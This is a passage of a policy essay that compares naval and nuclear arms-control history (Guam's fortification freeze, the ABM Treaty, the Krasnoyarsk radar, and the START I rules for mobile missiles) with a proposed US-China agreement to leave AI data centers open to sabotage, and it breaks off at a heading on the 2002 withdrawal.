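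On 23 February 1939 the House voted 205 to 168 to remove even the smaller request for Guam, because the work would be a provocation that "could hardly fail to alarm Japan", as the Wairarapa Times-Age put it in *Defence of Guam* (1939). A month earlier a White House spokesman had called the fortification of Guam a political question, best approached through negotiations with Japan, according to the Evening Post's *Political Question* (1939). Congress approved air stations that year at Midway and Wake, two other small American islands in the Pacific. The House refused the Guam money again in February 1940, by 123 votes to 114, as the Press Association reported in *Guam Island*. In February 1941 a congressional committee approved a similar project, now with bombproof shelters, according to the news report *Island bases get approval* (1941).

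Japan landed about 5,900 troops on Guam that December. The 547 American marines and sailors there surrendered on 10 December, two days after the first attack. The rejected harbor works would not have saved them. Leahy had told the senators that an enemy could easily take the island even with the improvements. Only the far more expensive fortress might have made a difference, and the navy never asked Congress for it.

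The Philippines differed because Manila Bay already had forts and a garrison. In July 1922 navy planners concluded that Japan could take both the Philippines and Guam before the American fleet arrived. The governor-general, Leonard Wood, protested that abandoning the islands would end in national dishonor. A year later the Joint Board approved a plan for the garrison to hold Manila Bay until the fleet came. Schofield wanted a force that could hold the bay for two months.

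When war came, the troops on the Bataan peninsula, beside the bay, held out for four months, and the island forts at the bay's entrance held out for five. This was more than Schofield had asked of them, but the plan also depended on the fleet, which did not come. Japan had crippled it at Pearl Harbor on the first day. The likelihood of strong Japanese bases in the mandated islands also kept the United States from sending reinforcements by the direct route, according to Proceedings' *Japan's Mandate In The Southwestern Pacific* (1942).

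### Peace or unreadiness

The freeze arguably removed a reason for war. An American fleet at a fortified Guam could have cut Japan's sea routes to the south, so Japan would have had an incentive to strike before the base was ready. Without such a base, neither navy could easily attack the other's homeland, and Japan could stop an expensive naval race without feeling unsafe. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes the conference's agreements as a joint effort to reduce tensions in the region. The United States and Japan did not fight each other while the treaty was in force, or for almost five years afterward.

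It is difficult to say how much of this was due to Article XIX, because at the same conference the powers also promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to keep China open to trade. The peace between Washington and Tokyo did not extend to China, where Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. The critic of April 1922 had foreseen something like this, calling the Far East a "localized experiment in disarmament" in which everyone except Japan would have to rely on promises. In the critic's view, the United States had given up its means of enforcing the other agreements.

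The navy's decline after 1922 went well beyond its bases. Walsh wrote that after the treaty, the slogan that America should lead the way to disarmament by example had lulled the country to sleep. Between the conference and the start of 1929, Japan laid down or funded 125 naval vessels, and the United States 11, not counting small river gunboats. The treaty had not required such restraint, since most of the neglected ships were of types it did not limit. The navy also spent only $10 million to $20 million a year on all its shore facilities in the mid-1930s, and in 1935 Congress appropriated nothing for them, according to the Navy Department Library's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II*. Given this reluctance to spend, Congress might well have left Guam undefended even without the treaty.

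Freedom to fortify did not guarantee safety either. Britain spent much of the period fortifying Singapore, and lost it to Japan in February 1942. The freeze probably did the most harm by making later construction look like a threat. After 14 years without any, members of Congress who wanted to avoid a war voted against even a breakwater at Guam. Japan hid its own construction, so it did not face that objection.

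The 1922 treaty suggests that a country with more to lose from leaving its AI projects vulnerable might still agree to do so in return for a different kind of concession. The United States left its Pacific bases weak because Japan accepted a smaller fleet. In a comparable deal, the United States might leave its larger data centers open to attack if China accepted a lower ceiling on its total compute. Both governments would have to verify two different promises, and the deal would last only as long as each thought the exchange worthwhile.

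## The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against each other's long-range missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Both countries accepted equal limits on the same kind of weapon, whereas the naval powers in 1922 had traded concessions on ships for concessions on bases.

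### Why missile defense seemed dangerous

In late 1966 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to build Nike-X, a system of radars and interceptor missiles that would defend the continental United States thinly and 25 cities more heavily. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, advised against trying to protect cities from a heavy Soviet attack. American security rested on what he called assured destruction, the ability to do unacceptable damage in a second strike. He thought Soviet leaders needed the same ability, so they would be "forced to react" to Nike-X by adding missiles, leaving Americans no safer. The United States had already spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on devices to help its own missiles get through Soviet defenses.

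A modest defense matters most after a first strike. Suppose country A has 300 interceptors that each stop one warhead, and could destroy 600 of country B's 1,000 warheads in a surprise attack.

| | B fires first | A fires first |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads B can launch | 1,000 | 400 |
| Warheads A intercepts | 300 | 300 |
| Warheads that reach A | 700 | 100 |

A's interceptors stop 30 percent of the attack if B fires first, which still leaves A ruined, but they stop 75 percent of the retaliation if A fires first. McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, estimated that 400 warheads of about a megaton each would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. By that estimate, 400 surviving warheads would be enough for B to deter A, but 100 might not be.

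B would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, while 700 warheads could still get through, and to build more in peacetime. If A could still destroy 60 percent of B's warheads, B would need 1,750 for 400 to arrive, so 300 interceptors would lead B to add 750 warheads. Real interceptors often miss, but McNamara argued that each side had to plan for the worst plausible case.

McNamara explained the problem to a "bemused" Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967 (National Security Archive, 2021). In September he made the case publicly, warning of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" (University of Toronto, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). But in the same speech he announced a thinner, $5 billion missile defense against China (press report, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*).

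The two positions were less contradictory than they sound, because McNamara objected to shielding cities from the Soviet Union. In his 1966 memorandum, he treated defending missile silos as a separate purpose that might be worth the money. He estimated that a limited system could save 200 to 300 American Minuteman missiles in a heavy attack. The United States could then use those missiles to retaliate, which would make a Soviet first strike less attractive.

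### How the two governments reached equal limits

President Johnson wanted a negotiated limit because a race in missile defenses would be expensive and because conservatives might punish him for forgoing defenses unilaterally. The Soviet Union at first refused to talk, then agreed too late for him to conclude a treaty in office. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) traces the idea of a negotiated limit through the Nixon administration, which came to office wanting a missile defense.

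In March 1969 Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a missile defense system with a dozen sites. The Senate split 50-50 on the first phase that August, and the vice president broke the tie in its favor. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not soon pay for the rest, so they began to favor a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had approved for the United States. Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief arms-control official, Gerard Smith, had wanted tight limits all along because they thought missile defense was destabilizing. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet Union accepted in principle.

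Laird and Packard soon had second thoughts. The Senate now seemed willing to pay for more sites if they protected missile fields, so in 1971 the Defense Department asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. It later wanted thousands of small interceptors beside American silos while the Soviet Union kept only its system at Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal terms.

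### What the treaty allowed and banned

The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* reproduces the full text and an official American summary. Article I banned a defense of national territory and also any "base for such a defense", meaning the groundwork that would let a country build one quickly. Each side could have one site around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not merge into a regional defense. Each site could have up to 100 interceptors on 100 launchers. A 1974 protocol limited each country to one site. By comparison, the American forces on alert in 1967 carried more than 2,200 warheads.

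The limits on radars were just as important, because interceptors are useless without radars to guide them. A large radar takes years to build and is hard to hide, while a factory can make interceptors indoors. The treaty allowed six radar complexes around a capital, each up to three kilometers across, and two large radars and 18 smaller ones at a silo field. Either country could build new radars to warn of a missile attack, but only along its borders and facing outward, where they would do little to guide interceptors over the interior.

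Article V banned developing, testing or deploying defenses at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Such systems could have spread far beyond the permitted sites. The treaty also banned launchers that could reload quickly or fire several interceptors at once, since either would have made a count of 100 launchers meaningless.

The negotiators also had to address weapons that might have two uses. In 1966, American intelligence agencies could not agree whether a Soviet system called Tallinn was meant to shoot down bombers, missiles or both. The treaty prohibited both countries from giving air-defense weapons the ability to stop long-range missiles and from testing them "in an ABM mode". Outsiders could observe a test, but the phrase "in an ABM mode" also needed interpretation. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most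 early disputes fell into such gray areas, and the two governments settled them by writing further agreed statements. An AI agreement would face a similar problem with an air-defense battery that happened to be near a data center.

Neither country could inspect the other's territory. Each relied on national technical means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other technical means or deliberately hide things from them. The concealment promise did not require changes in existing construction practices, so work already done under a roof could continue there. Through a Standing Consultative Commission, the two governments could raise suspicions privately and volunteer information. The treaty had no expiry date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests".

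### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was 479 feet long and 288 feet wide, according to the press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The nearest border was more than 450 miles away, and the radar pointed northeast, across Soviet territory. American officials feared that it was part of the groundwork for a nationwide defense and could help protect missile fields. The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

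In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the Krasnoyarsk radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. The Soviets seem to have chosen the site for convenience. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* explains that a legal site with the same coverage would have been in the far northeast of Siberia, where the climate would have made the radar very difficult to build and run. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, eventually told his American counterpart that it was an early-warning radar and that the builders had chosen the site to save trouble and money.

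The Soviet Union at first attached a condition to its compliance. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. The United States, which was pursuing its own missile-defense research, refused to make a concession in exchange for the end of a violation. When a review meeting in Geneva broke up that August, the Americans said that new nuclear agreements would be impossible while the radar stood. They also threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given them legal grounds to abandon the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

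The Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1988 and proposed turning the site into a space research center. In September 1989 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear forces, promised to take the radar down without conditions. The next month, Shevardnadze publicly admitted an "open violation" and compared the station's size to that of the Egyptian pyramids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also said that removing the radar would give Moscow the right to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England, which Moscow also considered violations. Dismantling began in May 1990, about seven years after the accusation.

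The treaty's wording helped settle the dispute. Because Article VI limited where a warning radar could stand and which way it could face, the United States did not have to prove what the Soviet Union intended. Even prominent American supporters of arms control, including McNamara and Smith, called the radar a violation. An AI agreement could copy this approach by limiting things satellites can see, such as excavation, instead of forbidding bunkers built for a hostile purpose.

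The time it took to settle the dispute is a worse precedent. One unfinished radar could not protect the Soviet Union from thousands of warheads, so the United States lost little by arguing for seven years. If a dispute over a buried data center took as long, the site could be running before it was settled. The United States could also withhold a new arms treaty that Gorbachev wanted. A state that expected its hidden project to bring lasting dominance might not care about losing the next agreement.

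### Protecting retaliation or protecting prevention

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the ABM Treaty as the culmination of efforts to safeguard "mutual vulnerabilities", a description that fits cities but not the weapons that threatened them. In 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers in underground silos and 656 more launchers on submarines, most of them hidden at sea. The treaty did not require either country to expose such forces, and it let each country defend a field of silos with interceptors.

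The treaty protected each side's ability to retaliate, whereas a ban on hardening data centers would protect each side's ability to strike preventively. Among nuclear weapons, the closest equivalent to an exposed data center is a land-based missile that an enemy can find and hit. Maurer notes that believers in stability consider such missiles dangerous and prefer submarines, because an attacker gains little by going after submarines it can't find.

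A defender of the analogy could match the parts differently. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that seeks an AI monopoly to a nuclear aggressor, and sabotage to the response that should deter it. The bid for dominance then corresponds to the first strike, and a bunker corresponds to the missile defense that would let the aggressor escape retaliation. On this view, banning bunkers serves the same purpose as banning interceptors.

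This version has a timing problem. A country with surviving submarines can retaliate days after an attack, when everyone knows that the attack happened. Sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so a government must act on a forecast and may lose its chance if it waits to be sure. Hendrycks and colleagues blur this difference when they write that nuclear powers learned that a bid to dominate "risked drawing a preemptive strike", because McNamara's assured destruction was a threat to respond after absorbing an attack.

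Hendrycks and colleagues point out that MAIM would add a shared vulnerability without removing the nuclear one, which makes leaving data centers exposed safer than leaving missiles exposed. But that safety comes from nuclear forces that both countries still protect, and it would exist with or without a limit on hardening.

### Whether Washington accepted vulnerability

Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) disputes the usual account of the treaty, in which the two superpowers recognized that neither could win a nuclear war and used the treaty to keep it that way. Green argues that they "don't appear to have believed" that neither could win. If they had, they would have seen no point in seeking further advantages, but the United States spent the 1970s acquiring weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos and planning for a long nuclear war. Green describes that decade's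 arms-control negotiations as producing little beyond very high ceilings on weapon numbers, "with the possible exception" of the ABM Treaty.

Green argues that American leaders saw the nuclear stalemate as fragile, because a technical advance could make one side's forces vulnerable. Merely making Moscow doubt its ability to retaliate might also bring political benefits. They therefore used treaties to cap the number of weapons, where the Soviet Union was strong, while competing in accuracy and submarine hunting. A former intelligence official told Green and a co-author that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea "on a signal", as Marc Trachtenberg recounts in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a collection of reviews by Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021).

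In the same collection, the political scientist Charles Glaser accepts that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than people outside government knew, but doubts that American leaders had such a coherent plan. The records Green found contain few arguments for using the new weapons to undermine Soviet retaliation, and leaders rarely asked how many Soviet warheads would survive an attack. Glaser also gives more weight to the military, whose support a treaty needed to pass the Senate. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, accuses Green of attacking a straw man. The critics' case is stronger on American motives than on American behavior, since Glaser agrees that civilian leaders consistently backed the new weapons.

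The Soviet Union also kept competing. The treaty's preamble says that limiting defenses would help curb the race in offensive weapons. But according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), General Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet arms-control official, said the treaty freed resources for a new generation of missiles with several warheads each. The institute is arguing against American restraint, so it has an interest in this account.

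Maurer thinks American officials supported the treaty for different reasons. Smith and Rogers wanted a permanent limit on a dangerous technology. Laird and Packard thought the United States would eventually build much better defenses than the Soviet Union, and wanted to hold the Soviets back until Congress would fund those defenses. The treaty let the United States keep a working site and research new kinds of defense, but not test them. American officials also insisted on the right to withdraw, which the Soviet delegates considered unnecessary. Maurer therefore sees the later American withdrawal as partly fulfilling what some of the treaty's backers had intended.

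If Green is right, the United States might sign a limit on hardening and then look for an advantage the limit did not cover, such as training methods that need fewer chips or better ways to disable Chinese data centers. China may be easier to persuade. Fiona Cunningham, another of Green's reviewers, observes that for decades China kept a small nuclear force meant only for retaliation and did not try to match the superpowers. However, it has recently been enlarging that force, and accepting a weaker arsenal is different from leaving an AI project open to attack.

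Maurer's account makes it easier to imagine the United States and China signing an agreement, though perhaps not one that lasts. NPEC, a research group on nuclear proliferation, summarizes the first rule of his later work as avoiding limits on technologies in which the United States has a decisive advantage. That rule counts against a ceiling on American compute. It might permit a ban on bunkers if officials thought China could build them faster, or if Congress and the AI companies would not pay for American ones. Laird favored strict limits in 1969 for a similar reason. Such a ban would last until one government decided it could gain more by building bunkers. A temporary ban might satisfy Hendrycks and Khoja, who want deterrence to hold only until states can move to something they can verify, but it would give both countries a reason to prepare for its end.

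## Limits on mobile and hidden missiles

A missile on a truck or a train is hard to destroy because an attacker does not know where to aim. It is also hard to count, which is a problem for any treaty that limits a country's missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union worked on this problem from 1972 to 1991. For several of those years the American government wanted to ban mobile missiles, but the two countries eventually agreed to allow them and make them countable. A limit on scattering AI compute would be closer to the proposed ban, which failed, than to the agreement they reached.

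### An American objection and a temporary ban

On the day they signed the ABM Treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. For five years, neither country could start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the freeze did not cover mobile launchers. The United States wanted to ban mobile launchers because they would be difficult to verify, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Soviet negotiators replied that the freeze should not apply to mobile launchers because neither country had any, and they also opposed a ban in later agreements.

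Six days before the signing, the American delegation withdrew its proposed ban on mobile launchers but announced that it would consider any deployment of them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) lists this as a unilateral statement, which did not bind the Soviet Union. Earlier that month the delegation had said that later talks should reduce "threats to the survivability of our respective strategic retaliatory forces". The two American aims conflicted, because mobility is one of the best ways to make a missile survive.

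SALT I repeated the ABM Treaty's rule against deliberately hiding things from satellites. The American delegation stressed that the rule applied to covered docks where submarines were fitted out or berthed. A roof over a dock makes a fleet harder to count but doesn't protect submarines at sea.

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. A protocol banned both countries from deploying mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, or testing missiles from them, until the end of 1981. After that, such launchers would count toward the treaty's limits unless both countries agreed to extend the ban, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979). The treaty itself, which was to run through 1985, banned mobile launchers for the heaviest missiles, but the United States never ratified it.

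In SALT II, the Soviet Union also promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16 missile, or to make its third stage. It was already deploying the other two stages as the SS-20, a mobile missile with a shorter range, so a stock of third stages might have let it build an intercontinental force quickly.

The treaty prohibited covering missile silos with shelters that would impede verification. This did little to make the missiles more vulnerable, since both sides already knew where the silos were.

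### 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

By then American planners no longer trusted silos to protect their missiles. The Defense Department (1980) traced its search for an alternative to the mid-1960s, when it first expected fixed targets to become vulnerable. More accurate Soviet missiles with several warheads each made the problem urgent. Carter planned to hide 200 of the new MX missiles among about 4,600 concrete shelters in the Southwest, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*. Time's *Wanted* put the cost at $40 billion and compared the plan to a gigantic shell game.

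Each missile would have its own closed set of 23 shelters. Crews would assemble it in the open, where Soviet satellites could see it, and bring it in along a special road that they would then block. Inside the set, a covered transporter would visit every shelter, so an observer could not tell where it had left the missile. Crews could remove panels from the shelter roofs to show satellites that the set held only one missile. An inspection could reveal the missile's position, so crews would move it again afterward. The Soviet Union would know that there were 200 missiles but not which shelters held them.

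The MX carried ten warheads. If one Soviet warhead always destroyed one shelter, the value of secrecy would be as follows:

| What Soviet planners know | Warheads needed to destroy all 200 missiles | American warheads destroyed for each one used |
|---|---|---|
| The shelter that holds each missile | 200 | 10 |
| Only that each set of 23 shelters holds one missile | 4,600 | 0.43 |

If the missiles' locations stayed secret, an attacker would use up more than two warheads for every one it destroyed. If it fired 2,300 warheads at half the shelters, about 100 missiles, carrying 1,000 warheads in total, would survive on average. If a spy or a sensor found the missiles, 200 warheads would be enough to destroy all of them.

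The plan also depended on a limit on Soviet warheads. SALT II would have allowed each side 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads and up to ten warheads on each missile, for a maximum of 8,200, though many Soviet missiles carried fewer than ten. Without a limit, the Soviet Union could have added a warhead for every shelter. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, warned that the United States might then need a larger MX system, a missile defense or both. The ABM Treaty would have restricted the missile defense.

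SALT II banned additional fixed launchers, so the United States had to treat the shelters as hiding places, not as launchers. Soviet officials might have wondered how long the empty ones would remain only hiding places. In *Note From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Scowcroft sent President George H. W. Bush a 1989 staff paper that raised this problem about a similar plan with vertical shelters, which a country could rapidly convert into hardened silos and load with spare missiles. The staff considered such a system far less verifiable than missiles on trucks or trains.

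Congress's Office of Technology Assessment still listed the shelters among five feasible ways to base the MX, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied*. But critics attacked the plan's cost and technology. Ronald Reagan was among them during the 1980 presidential campaign, and he abandoned the plan as president. In 1983 a commission led by Scowcroft recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos and developing a small mobile missile, later called Midgetman, as a less vulnerable companion. The United States eventually deployed 50 MX missiles, all in the kind of silo the shelters were meant to replace.

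### The American proposal to ban mobile missiles

In late 1985, shortly before Reagan's first summit with Gorbachev, the United States proposed banning all mobile land-based missiles. The Soviet Union would have had to give up two missiles it was already deploying, the SS-24 and the SS-25, while the United States would have given up Midgetman, which it had not yet built. The Christian Science Monitor's *For US, USSR work remains before summit* reports that the proposal baffled members of Congress, who had accepted the MX missile partly in return for Midgetman. Time's *Reagan Makes a New Offer* explains that Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, had added the ban to toughen the American offer, and that the Pentagon had never much wanted Midgetman.

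The Soviet Union also depended more on land-based missiles, which made up 75 percent of its nuclear force, compared with 25 percent for the United States. More accurate American submarine missiles would soon threaten its silos. A ban would have kept most of the Soviet force where the United States could target it, while most of the American force stayed at sea or on bombers. In a similar agreement on data centers, the United States would be in the Soviet position because it has more compute to expose than China does.

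Supporters of the ban argued that nobody could reliably verify the number of mobile missiles in so large a country. Critics pointed out that the United States had counted exactly 441 Soviet SS-20s. Americans were also concerned that mobile missiles were hard to target. One expert told the Christian Science Monitor that they were a target planner's "nightmare", and the staff paper that Scowcroft forwarded mentioned deterrence as a possible reason to limit the number of mobile Soviet targets. The proposed ban was therefore partly an attempt to keep Soviet missiles where the United States could hit them. The Soviet Union did not accept it.

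The United States officially supported the ban for almost four years, partly as a bargaining tactic. In *Memorandum From the Chief Negotiator on Strategic Offensive Arms*, Lehman told Reagan that dropping it would be a concession the Soviets had not earned, and suggested first asking them how they would resolve American concerns. By May 1988 the United States was willing to discuss how to verify a limit on mobile missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Mobile Missile Deal Seen* reports that a Soviet general attributed the change to a workable Pentagon plan for putting the MX on rail cars, but that an American official denied the policy had changed.

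In 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney wanted to keep the ban on mobile missiles until the Soviet Union accepted effective verification and Congress committed itself to American mobile missiles. He warned that otherwise only the Soviet Union might have them. In September Secretary of State James Baker said the United States would lift the ban if Congress funded American mobile missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Changes Missile Stand in Negotiations*. Officials later revived the idea of a narrower ban, on mobile missiles with more than one warhead, the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Minuet* (1990) reported. The final treaty allowed existing mobile missiles with multiple warheads but generally limited new types to one.

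### How START I made mobile missiles countable

Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991. It allowed each country 4,900 warheads on long-range ballistic missiles, of which no more than 1,100 could be on mobile land-based ones. The Soviet Union had proposed allowing 1,600 on mobile missiles. The State Department's *START Treaty* sets out the treaty's other rules, which made it possible to check the total.

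In peacetime, each truck-mounted launcher had to be based in a restricted area of at most five square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers per area. The sheds there could not have room for more launchers than the government had declared. Each restricted area was inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, about the size of Mississippi. Launchers could leave the restricted area for routine movements and exercises, but could leave the deployment area only to relocate or to disperse in a crisis. Similar rules applied to missiles on trains, which each country could base at no more than seven garrisons.

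The two-layer design was a compromise. The United States first wanted only small areas of 25 square kilometers, and the Soviet Union proposed surrounding them with larger ones. Powell, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, advised Reagan in 1988 to accept the Soviet proposal and to confine exercises to the larger areas. Reagan approved the change over the objection of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that troops could no longer train the way they would have to fight.

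The treaty gave each government several ways to check the count:

- Seven times a year, it could ask the other to display weapons for its satellites. For trucks, a request could cover up to a tenth of the deployed launchers, all at one base. Within 12 hours, crews had to open the shed roofs and park the launchers beside the sheds or halfway out of them. They had to leave them there until 18 hours after the request.
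- Inspectors could stay permanently at factories that made mobile missiles and count the missiles produced. They could also visit certain suspect sites to check for secret assembly.
- Every mobile missile had a unique identifier, which the State Department's *Notification Protocol* required governments to report when missiles moved between categories or places. Each side also gave the other the coordinates of its bases and deployment areas.
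- Each country could keep no more than 250 spare missiles and 110 spare launchers for its mobile force.

These rules worked together. If a display revealed even one launcher too many at a base, that was a violation. A government could try to hide extra missiles in a forest, but it would first have to get them past the inspectors at the factory or build them in a secret plant. The limit on spares made it harder to assemble a second force from declared stocks. According to an American analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, many of these secondary limits were meant to prevent rapid reloading or a sudden increase in the deployed force.

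Factory monitoring required concessions from both countries. The United States had never tested an intercontinental missile from a mobile launcher, but in *Telegram From the Department of State*, Baker offered to admit Soviet monitors to the plant that made the MX's first-stage motor. In return, the United States wanted its own monitors at the plant for the Soviet SS-24.

START I allowed the missiles to go out of view during a crisis. Either country could declare an operational dispersal, send out any number of launchers for as long as it liked, and suspend inspections, displays and most notices until the dispersal ended. If one attacking warhead could wreck launchers over 100 square kilometers, covering a single deployment area of the maximum size would take 1,250 warheads, about a quarter of all the missile warheads the treaty allowed. The ban on concealment also exempted cover at missile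 bases and in deployment areas.

The missiles were much more vulnerable before they dispersed. One warhead could destroy ten launchers within five square kilometers. According to the staff paper that Scowcroft forwarded, some officials worried that missiles on trains, which would also have to leave their garrisons in a crisis to survive, could help provoke a Soviet first strike. Others answered that the garrisons made the force more predictable, and that once the trains were in commercial traffic, an attacker would have to search or bombard the whole rail network.

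One clause of START I came closer to limiting hardening by banning underground facilities that missile submarines could enter. Such facilities would have made submarines in port harder to count and destroy, so the ban made verification easier and left those submarines exposed. Neither country had to give up much, probably because submarines on patrol could still hide at sea.

### Counting chips and being able to hit them

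Most of these rules let a rival check how many missiles existed while still allowing the missiles to escape an attack. A limit on dispersing AI compute would have to let the rival find enough of it to stop a project, even in a crisis. This is a larger concession, and the American military's objections to much milder limits suggest that it would be hard to obtain. A right to disperse in an emergency, which made START I acceptable to both countries, would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement.

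START I's tools would be more useful for a ceiling on total compute. Factory monitoring is the most promising of them, because few plants can make the most advanced chips, and Abecassis has suggested drawing a line at chip production. But monitors at a missile plant only had to look for objects large enough to be missile stages, and AI chips are far smaller and more numerous. Many advanced chips are also made in Taiwan, so the United States and China could not monitor all production by opening their own factories to each other.

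Identifiers and limits on spares would carry over fairly well from missiles to AI chips. Inspectors could check the serial numbers of a sample of chips against a declared list, and a limit on uninstalled chips would make it harder to equip a secret site with stored chips. Neither measure would reveal what the installed chips were computing.

Satellite displays would add less, since the largest data centers are already visible and opening a roof would not show what the chips were doing. Displays also work only at declared sites, so they would not reveal unknown ones. START I's rule for new silos might be more useful. A silo counted once builders had finished the excavation and poured the concrete, or 12 months after they started digging, whichever came first. A similar rule could cover a data center while it was still under construction and easy to stop.

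Countries could easily exchange the coordinates of data centers, but these would help an attacker more than the coordinates exchanged for mobile missiles did. The coordinates of a deployment area left an attacker with a region the size of a state to search, and those of a base were useful only while the launchers were there. A data center cannot move, so its coordinates are enough to target it for as long as it operates.

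The computation can move, however. A government could copy its model weights to several declared data centers and continue a project at any that survived, much as the MX plan would have moved a missile among shelters. If ten sites could each run the project, a rival would have to disable all ten to stop it, even if all were above ground and publicly mapped. Building nine spare sites on the scale of Abilene, at $32 billion each, would cost $288 billion. But companies already have many data centers to serve customers, and a government might be able to take over some of them in an emergency. An agreement against dispersal would therefore have to limit the number of sites that could run a project, as well as their locations.

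## The 2002 US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 June 2002, thirty years after signing it. President George W. Bush justified the withdrawal by saying that the treaty hindered defense against terrorists and small hostile states, none of which had signed it, rather than by accusing Russia of a breach. An agreement to keep AI projects vulnerable would have a similar weakness, because a data center left unprotected against one rival may also be open to other attackers.

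### A threat from outside the treaty

In 1995 American intelligence agencies thought a new long-range missile threat was unlikely to emerge for at least 10 to 15 years. Many in Congress disagreed, and Congress set up the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, a group of nine experts led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. Its *Executive Summary*, published in July 1998, warned that North Korea or Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. It added that the US government might not know about the decision for several of those years.

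The commissioners' estimate differed from the agencies' partly because the commissioners assumed a lower standard for the missiles. A country that only wanted to threaten a few cities did not need many missiles, or accurate and reliable ones. It could also get foreign help and hide much of the work. The commissioners noted that North Korea had deployed an earlier missile, the No Dong, long before the US government realized it.

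Less than seven weeks later, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but the launch strengthened support in Washington for missile defense. In September 1999 the intelligence agencies issued a more alarming estimate, the first to describe what enemies could do over the next 15 years as well as what analysts thought most likely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Threat to U.S. ‘Serious,’ Report Warns*.

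The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* later called the commission's report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". North Korea first successfully tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, 19 years after the report and 15 after the treaty ended. The commission's defenders could reply that the five years in its forecast began with a decision that outsiders could not date, but that also made the forecast nearly impossible to disprove at the time.

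Congress acted on the warning in May 1999 by passing the *National Missile Defense Act of 1999*, which made it US policy to deploy a defense of the whole country against "limited" missile attack as soon as the technology allowed. The ABM Treaty banned even a limited defense of national territory, but the act did not mention the treaty. President Bill Clinton signed it in July without committing himself to deployment. The Arms Control Association reported that he would decide the next year, based on the technology, the threat, the cost and arms control. In *Statement on Signing the National Missile Defense Act of 1999*, Clinton (1999) also raised the possibility of negotiating amendments to the treaty.

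Documents collected by the Federation of American Scientists include a protocol drafted in 2000 for that purpose. The talks failed. Russia insisted that the treaty was the cornerstone of strategic stability, while the United States would not accept any limits on its options for national missile defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* (2010). In September 2000 Clinton put off deployment because he lacked confidence in the technology.

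Some Americans wanted to end the treaty well before anyone cited North Korea's rocket as a reason. A study group at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, recommended ending it in 1995, according to speakers in the foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*. The North Korean threat gave them an argument that did not depend on distrusting Russia.

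### Six months' notice

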